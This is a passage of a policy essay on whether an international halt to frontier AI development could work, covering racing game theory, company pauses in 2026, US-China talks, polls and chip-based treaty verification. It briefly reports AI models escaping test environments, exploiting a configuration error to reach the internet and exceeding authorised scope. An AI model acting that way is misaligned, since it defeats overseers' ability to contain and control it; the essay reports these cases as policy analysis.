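The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how badly an agreement to stop can fail. Its members promised never to develop or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had already given them up in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and expected little military benefit from biological ones. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 one of its facilities accidentally released anthrax and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president did not admit the truth until 1992.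 Violations were hard to detect because the treaty provided for no inspections and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory.

Even so, the United States did not restart its own programme, and most countries never had one. Governments that saw little use for the weapons complied with the treaty most reliably.

AI fits none of these cases well. Large data centres are easier to detect than a hidden laboratory, but AI is worth far more than a cloned child or, to most governments, a biological weapon. The precedents make a short pause plausible if a few developers control the work, and lasting restraint plausible if few people want what they are giving up. None of them shows lasting restraint over something that both governments and investors value highly.

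### When does racing pay?

Suppose two countries can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. If one wins and there is no catastrophe, it gains V and its rival loses V. If either country races, there is a chance p of a catastrophe in which each loses L. If both hold back, neither gains or loses anything.

When the rival holds back, a country that races can expect (1 − p)V − pL. That is better than zero only if:

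(1 − p)V > pL, which is the same as p < V/(V + L)

If a government would gain 1 unit from winning the AI race and lose 9 from a catastrophe, it should expect to gain from racing only if it puts the risk of catastrophe below 10%. At any higher risk, it would lose on average by racing, even with no competitor.

If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the gain and loss of V cancel out and each expects −pL. A country that holds back while its rival races expects −pL − (1 − p)V, which is worse. With the same prize and loss, the payoffs for one country are:

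| This country | Its rival | Payoff if p is 5% | Payoff if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Holds back | Races | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At a risk of 5%, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race, and each ends up with −0.45 when it could have had zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is what most people have in mind when they call a halt unrealistic.

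When governments put the danger from AI at 20%, a country does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races, which makes this an assurance game. Neither side has a reason to break a halt if it trusts the other to keep it, but a government that expects the other to cheat will race. The two columns differ only in how dangerous the governments think AI is, so evidence about the danger could change the game even if the rivals dislike each other as much as before.

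The trust required depends on the risk. If s is the chance that the rival really holds back, holding back is the better choice when:

s > (1 − p)V / (pL)

The higher the risk of catastrophe, the less confident a government needs to be that its rival will also stop. It needs to be 90% confident if the risk is 11% (just above the threshold), 44% if the risk is 20%, and 11% if the risk is 50%. Hostile countries need more confidence. If each cares twice as much about who wins, so that V is 2, the confidence required at a 20% risk rises from 44% to 89%.

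The game assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If competition made both sides careless and raised the risk from 20% to above 29%, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival raced.

Grace makes a similar point with a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one of her examples, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. The other side's best choice is to put everything into safety. It is then certain to lose the race, but half the value of its safety work carries over to the rival. Grace thinks her models are probably not very good, but they do show that racing can be a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself.

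### The most optimistic builder decides

Rival governments may disagree about the danger. If one puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will race to develop AI whatever the other does. The second would prefer that both halt, but since the first won't, it does better to race too.

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will underestimate the risk. Suppose the true risk is 20%, and each of ten developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it low enough to make racing worthwhile. If their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them goes ahead (1 − 0.9^10). Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Developers read much of the same evidence, so their errors are partly shared, which lowers the chance. On the other hand, people who think AI is safe are more likely to start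 AI companies.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition affects safety. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (certain disaster) and 1 (no risk). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, if the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, if a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

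If everyone knows how capable everyone else is, the leading team's safety depends on its lead, Δ:

safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

A leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 settles for a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. At any higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster drops to 40%. The scale is artificial, so these are not forecasts, and no team in the model can choose to stay out of the race. Within those limits, a larger lead or less hostile rivals let the leader take more care without being overtaken.

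Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and so can telling teams how close their rivals are, because teams that know this take more risks. This is a problem for plans to make companies publish how capable their models are, since a company may learn that it has almost no lead. The players in an assurance game need different information, namely whether the others are keeping their promises.

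### What the companies did in 2026

Only OpenAI's two pauses came close to a halt, and together they lasted about four weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company suspended frontier training and moved resources to safety in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Training of GPT-6 Astra stopped for just over two weeks, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express.

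OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

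OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. According to Reuters, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was not a halt, because withholding a model does not prevent the company from using it or training a better one.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent access, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Altman and Musk backed him within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the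 direction correct. Altman also promised to admit evaluators, but none of the three committed his company to a slower pace.

On 30 November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months over a Chinese one.

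The real sacrifice is probably smaller. Anthropic's smaller research runs continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts, and that the company released new products as usual.

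Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable, Business Standard reports. Its staff can still use the previous model, so the company loses only the extra research speed the new one would provide. If the new model would speed up research by 10%, the wait delays the company by a little over a day. If it would double the pace, the delay is a week. Amodei wants a law that starts with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would delay a company by five to eight days in the first case and 30 to 45 in the second. The rule slows research most after a large jump in capability, when a slowdown is most useful.

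Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown how much its caution hurt its competitive position. OpenAI described a "real competitive cost" from the September pause but gave no figure. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the training delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, though they don't seem to have feared it.

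### Promises that depend on other companies

Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They also complained that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. This is the position of a player in an assurance game, though OpenAI may only want to appear to hold it.

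OpenAI suggests basing its thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's past scores, measured as the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics at around 0.76, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at a score of 0.76.

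Only 0.15 points on this scale separate GPT-4 from a model that does original mathematics, so a small mistake in placing the limit could matter a great deal. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare, and the measure doesn't capture gains from later training in reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay leaves open where the first limit would lie, who would check it and what would happen to a company that ignored it.

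Amodei wants legislation instead of an agreement among companies. In one version of his plan, a regulator could block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match. If safeguards never improved enough, development would halt at those levels, and OpenAI's limits would have the same effect. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore accepted a conditional halt in principle, but neither has specified the condition.

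A private agreement between companies could also be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Some critics question why companies ask for rules, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that suits it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas this debate is happening in the open.

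On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, and called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "lazy", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He wanted the industry to leave its "default path" but did not propose a halt. In a later post he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. He also repeated Mark Zuckerberg's call for companies to spend the vast majority of their computing power on serving customers instead of on recursive self-improvement, as ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports. Such a rule would slow research, but a company that bought enough chips could follow it without stopping any of its research.

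None of the companies supports an open-ended stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

An agreement that also bound China would remove the first reason but leave the other two. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Zvi suspects he would not, and finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible. If Zvi is right, more trust between rivals would not be enough to bring Anthropic into a halt, because the company disagrees with supporters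 of a halt about where the danger lies.

### What governments have agreed to

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk and to limit one use of AI. Neither has agreed to slow its development.

In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Two months later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC on 20 November that this means neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

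No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to the American broadcaster VOA, so outsiders must rely mainly on Bessent's description of it. Joe Biden and Xi agreed to less in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put that in writing.

The new agreement could still prevent a disaster, since a person might refuse an order that a machine would carry out. But human involvement can become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under pressure might start relying on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. The agreement also does not limit how capable the systems become.

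Bessent himself said it had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and that American companies must keep their lead. Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent abroad. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also said people have to watch it and be careful.

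Trump had already rejected Amodei's proposal in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese government was no more receptive, and *Global Times*, a state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That reading had some basis, because Amodei had combined the slowdown with tighter controls on chip sales to China.

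In terms of the two-country game, Trump's remark expresses a belief that V is large. China's objection shows that the players are not equal, which the game leaves out. A halt that froze both countries in place would preserve the American lead, so China would have more to lose from it. An agreement might have to offer China something in return, such as access to chips or a share in the benefits of existing systems.

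Public refusals can also be bargaining positions. Grace points out that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, China is well placed to propose that both slow down, and vice versa. She also notes that countries with very different cultures have adopted similar limits on technologies such as human cloning, often without a treaty. They did so when they saw the dangers similarly. American and Chinese leaders have not shown that they consider superintelligence dangerous enough to give up the race.

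The new US Congress, which meets in January 2027, could pass a national halt without China's agreement. But most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then the president's signature. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Given what Trump has said, a bill like the one from Sanders and Casar would probably need that majority, which means many Republican votes.

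A narrower measure, such as mandatory testing or Amodei's waiting period, has better prospects because members of Congress could attach it to a defence or spending bill that the president wants to sign. Several forecasters expect AI that can take over AI research before Trump's term ends in January 2029. If they are right, a national halt before such AI arrives would require Trump to change his mind or a large part of his party to break with him.

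### What researchers and the public want

AI researchers were divided when a large survey last asked them about the pace of AI progress. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Only 5% chose "much slower", the option closest to a halt. Their views may have changed now that models can do original mathematics and break into other companies' computers.

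The American public is more cautious, but support for a pause depends on how the question is worded. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter calling for a pause, and asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". About 69% said yes. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a similar question that spring but mentioned that other experts disagreed, and found 51% in support and 25% opposed. YouGov's result may therefore have been many points higher because its question mentioned only supporters of a pause.

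The Future of Life Institute reported in October 2025 that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept development given good evidence of safety. Amodei could agree that development should wait for proof of safety, since he says he would stop if he thought AI could not be built safely. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, but that does not make its figure wrong.

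In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. This is strong support for a slowdown, but the poll didn't measure support for a halt because Gallup did not offer that as an answer.

None of these questions mentioned what people might have to give up, such as new medicines or a lead over China. Nor did they measure whether anyone would change their vote over AI. Grace suspected in 2022 that most people already found superintelligent machines worrying but did not rank them among the world's most pressing problems. She also noted that opinion can change within weeks, as it did in February 2020 among people who had paid little attention to the new coronavirus.

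## Could violations be detected and deterred?

A government that would prefer a halt to a race still needs to know whether its rival is complying. Proposals for verifying compliance focus on the chips that developers need to train models. Searching for forbidden models would not work, because a model is a file that one person can carry on a portable drive.

### Why the proposals rest on chips

A handful of companies control the supply of AI chips. As Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in MIRI's draft treaty, Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. To make chips secretly, a country would have to reproduce most of this supply chain, though China has already built part of its own.

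Training a frontier model also takes thousands of chips working together. The usual unit of measurement is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second in training. A single H100 would need 32 years to reach 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for a training run, while 10,000 would need little more than a day.

Large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

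AI chips are a bottleneck that inspectors could track, much as nuclear inspectors track the material needed for a bomb. But a data center has many lawful uses, so inspectors would need to know what its chips are being used for as well as where they are.

### Inspection under MIRI's draft

Each treaty member would have 120 days to find all clusters larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and gather them in declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals would be affected. The member would give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, update it at least every 90 days, and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

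Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size is too slow to be of much use to a cheat:

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to 10^22 operations (monitoring begins) | Time to 10^24 operations (the limit) | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 4 months | Day 100 |
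| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last column conflicts with the treaty text, which sets a deadline of 120 days for every covered cluster. Most chips are in a few large sites, so starting late on the small ones leaves out only a small share. But a hundred unregistered clusters of 16 chips could together reach the limit in about a week if their owners could link them efficiently, which is why the draft also bans research into training across scattered sites.

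At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the work the operator had reported. They would mainly need to determine whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables can restrict a site to running existing models. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because a model in training spends much of its time attempting problems. If inspectors could not tell which the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

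To train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to show the technical body its code and data beforehand and use only approved techniques. Training could start only after an American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site had both agreed in writing.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan complicates this, because it makes most of the chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

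A member that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours and a limit of 20 inspections a year in any one country. A serious weakness is that every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to consent, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council votes against it. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side would still not know what was in the building.

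Inspection also reveals some government secrets. A register of every large data centre would help anyone planning to attack them. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners at sensitive sites such as military data centres, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably start at those sites.

### The chips that nobody finds

No search would find every chip. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends, but does not predict, a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips from electricity use and the manufacturers' customer records. They would then move the chips to sites that the other side could audit. Each country would have to assume that the other had hidden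 the remaining 1.5%.

That remainder would be enough for a lot of AI training. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. If the shares are the same today and the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s, China could hide the equivalent of 45,000 H100s and the United States 225,000.

| Training run | With 45,000 hidden chips | With 225,000 hidden chips |
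|---|---|---|
| Limit in MIRI's draft (10^24 operations) | 6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | 5 days | 1 day |
| Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26) | 130 days | 26 days |

A rule that sounds equal would therefore leave the Americans with five times as many hidden chips as China, giving China more to fear. The times in the table are too short in one respect, because they assume the hidden chips work as a single cluster. If agencies can find sites with 10,000 chips, a government would have to spread 45,000 over at least five sites, which would slow training.

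The 98.5% figure may also be optimistic for China. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. Smugglers have tried to keep these chips out of the records. To leave no more than 45,000 hidden, inspectors would have to find at least 55% of them if the low estimate is right and more than 95% if the high one is.

Even so, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from its hidden 1.5%, Astral Codex Ten reports. The secret programme would need systems far beyond GPT-4 or Grok 4, and it could not easily get new chips. The actual time would depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve.

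### Which tools exist

| Tool | State of development |
|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data for large sites | Available now |
| Sales records and export controls | In use, but smugglers evade them |
| Resident inspectors, cameras and seals | Routine at nuclear sites, but nobody runs them for rival countries' AI chips |
| Software that reports a chip's location | Feasible, but owners can decline the update and a government could probably defeat it |
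| Slow cables that prevent training | Feasible with current training methods |
| Tamper-resistant controls inside chips, including remote shutdown | Designs and early research |

The last row matters most for a long agreement, because remote controls would replace much of the work of resident inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop controls that can resist a capable government. Building them into new chips or retrofitting old ones might then take one to two years more. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the sites or the chips would have to stay off.

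Plan A relies on monitoring technology that would take one to two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of Plan A and has recommended grants to organisations developing such technology, so he is not a neutral judge of how soon it will be ready.

Even the simpler tools need political support. In May 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommended location checks to keep scarce chips away from smugglers. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for faster work on verification technology for parties that distrust each other. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. These steps don't commit anyone to a halt, but they would shorten the delay if governments later wanted to halt.

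### Why a fixed limit ages

If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given result to a third each year, then after four years 10^25 operations would achieve what takes 3^4 × 10^25, or about 8 × 10^26, today. A limit of 10^25 operations, half the size of GPT-4's training run, would by then allow a model comparable to one trained today with more computation than Grok 4 used.

The threefold figure is uncertain. It comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which estimated that the operations needed for a given result halve about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That range corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The economists who studied recursive self-improvement cite one estimate of tenfold.

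| Yearly gain from algorithms | What 10^25 operations buy after four years, in today's terms |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | about 10^26 |
| 3-fold | about 8 × 10^26 |
| 5.3-fold | about 8 × 10^27 |
| 10-fold | 10^29 |

The limit's effective size differs about a thousandfold between the top and bottom rows, so nobody setting a limit today can be confident of what it will permit in four years. Some algorithms help only in very large training runs, which a limit would prevent, so the gain for smaller runs may be lower than these estimates.

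The same arithmetic applies to the chips that inspectors ignore. If efficiency tripled every year for four years, 16 H100s could do the work of about 1,300 today and train the equivalent of a present-day 10^24 FLOP model in nine days instead of two years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor those machines and think it would be wrong to try.

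Algorithmic progress also casts doubt on Plan A's estimate that a secret programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Hidden chips that make up 1.5% of a country's stock need a 67-fold gain in efficiency to match what the whole stock could do at the start. If efficiency triples each year, that takes less than four years. For it to take a full decade, efficiency would have to grow only about 1.5-fold a year. Gaining a decisive advantage could take longer than matching the original stock, but an estimate of more than ten years is hard to defend unless the agreement also slows research on algorithms or the secret programme is cut off from most of it.

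### Agreements have a clock

More chips can weaken a pause even if nobody improves the algorithms. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind, both of which have paused AI progress. If the follower secretly restarts on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. That is twice the original lead, because the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less to copy as it gets closer.

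The countries keep adding computing power during the pause, however. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months. He also assumes that making research twice as fast takes four times as much computing power, so the pace of research a country could achieve doubles every year. A follower that cheats later starts from the same position but moves faster:

| Start of the secret programme | Time to catch up |
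|---|---|
| First day of the pause | 12 months |
| After one year | 8.61 months |
| After two years | 5.74 months |

Inspectors who take ten months to discover a violation would be fast enough at the beginning but too slow after a year, even though the visible gap between the countries would not have changed.

Gan then asks when cheating pays. In his example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and the other side does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. If p is the chance of timely detection, cheating stops paying when:

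1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5

This holds when p is at least 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, reaching 32% takes more inspection and costs more. Under Gan's cost assumptions, monitoring becomes more expensive than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months.

That date is only an illustration, because the payoffs and the monitoring cost are not based on evidence. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until at least month 31.8, near the end of the three-year pause in the example. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. Even at the original cost, the agreement could not start if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, because the follower would then catch up in 4.4 months. Gan treats overtaking the frozen leader as decisive in itself, but in his simulation the leader can restart on schedule and still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human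 scientists in every field.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that weighs average gains, but a government that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of succeeding. Supporters of a halt who think one secret superintelligence could kill everyone would want much better odds. Cutting the chance of successful cheating to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country in the example would pay for.

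In Gan's model, the catch-up time stops falling only if the follower's research capacity stops growing. An agreement could try to stop that growth by capping each country's total computing power. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council could limit yearly chip production, and a ban on designing more efficient chips would keep replacement chips from adding much capacity. These limits would also make computing power scarcer for everyone who uses AI lawfully.

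Other terms would let an agreement survive a shorter catch-up time. If both countries committed to the same safety research, cooperation would be worth more to each of them, and the agreement in the example could last until month 25.5. Faster responses would also help, since a two-month delay between detecting a violation and restarting would end the agreement in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. Plan A's pause would last five years, so its terms would have to be considerably better than those in Gan's example.

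### Limits on research

Limits on chips would have to become stricter every year if research on algorithms continued freely. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the operations needed about 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work.

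Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. People who reported violations could get asylum abroad.

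Enforcing limits on AI research would involve surveillance and censorship, including of people who had done nothing wrong. The leading AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and any of them might have to ask whether an idea for training models was legal to publish. The technical body could later change which ideas were covered. In the United States, a ban on publication would face a First Amendment challenge. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

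Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the present course carries a much greater risk of tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They note that the United States already restricts nuclear research. To limit abuse, they propose narrow powers, oversight by several countries and openness about how officials use the powers.

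The comparison will persuade people who already expect superintelligence soon. Everyone else will see a definite loss of freedom meant to prevent a speculative danger. The nuclear precedent is also imperfect, because a bomb design has few peaceful uses, whereas the same training method can produce a dangerous model or a better translator.

A determined government might violate the restrictions without being caught. The draft's commentary concedes that a small team working on an unfamiliar approach to AI might need only ordinary computers. Large programmes can stay hidden too. Western governments learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union had promised not to have such weapons.

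According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A includes easy measures to slow the spread of better chips and algorithms, but it aims to reach its goals within a decade or two rather than impose the authoritarian measures that a complete stop might require. This protects more freedom but assumes that the hardest safety problems can be solved in that time.

### From sanctions to force

In Gan's game, a country that catches its rival cheating responds by restarting its own programme. This threat works worst for governments that fear AI most. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even after its rival has cheated, because a race would be worse. The threat becomes believable only after about six months, once safety research has made a race less deadly.

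Under MIRI's draft, a member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. If these failed, or in an emergency, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb the hardware. Members could do the same to countries outside the treaty, and they would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

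Scher and colleagues point to precedents for using force. The Stuxnet malware, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, could start a nuclear war, and a promise not to retaliate would offer little assurance after a strike. The threat of force is therefore less believable against the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, than against weaker countries.

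Bad intelligence makes the use of force more dangerous. Suppose agencies suspect 100 sites and two are training forbidden models. If their evidence identifies 90% of the guilty sites and wrongly implicates 5% of the innocent ones, they will accuse about seven sites, of which about five will be innocent. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Inspectors who can enter a building reduce this risk, so the veto over challenge inspections increases it as well as making detection less reliable.

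Scher and colleagues reply that force is a last resort, and that no agreement can stop a country from acting when it believes its survival is at stake. They would rather write down when an attack is acceptable, require the attacker to say publicly what would end it, and have the Council review the attack afterwards. But the Council decides by consensus, so neither the United States nor China would have to accept a ruling against itself.

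### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, propose a different kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would last, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They expect states to deter one another by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

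If the United States tried to build superintelligence alone, it might lose control of the system, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either outcome would be bad for China, so China would have a reason to wreck the project before it succeeded. It could start by having spies spoil a training run, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the buildings if nothing else worked. American leaders who expected this would see less point in racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that great powers are already in roughly this position, and want them to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

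MAIM needs less trust than a treaty, because no government has to give up anything or let inspectors in. But the line that would trigger sabotage is less clear than in nuclear deterrence. Everyone can see a nuclear attack, whereas AI research advances gradually and partly in secret, so a rival might strike too late or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance. Sabotage may also only delay a project, because the developer can keep copies of its models and code elsewhere. And each side would have an incentive to protect its data centres so well that the other could no longer threaten them, which would remove the deterrent.

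The two approaches could be combined. A register of chips would show each country what the other was building, which would make sabotage by mistake less likely. The possibility of sabotage would give both countries a reason to keep the register accurate. Neither approach would help much if algorithms improved until a few hundred chips were enough to build a dangerous system, because governments would then have trouble finding the site to inspect or attack it.

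## Would a halt do more good than harm?

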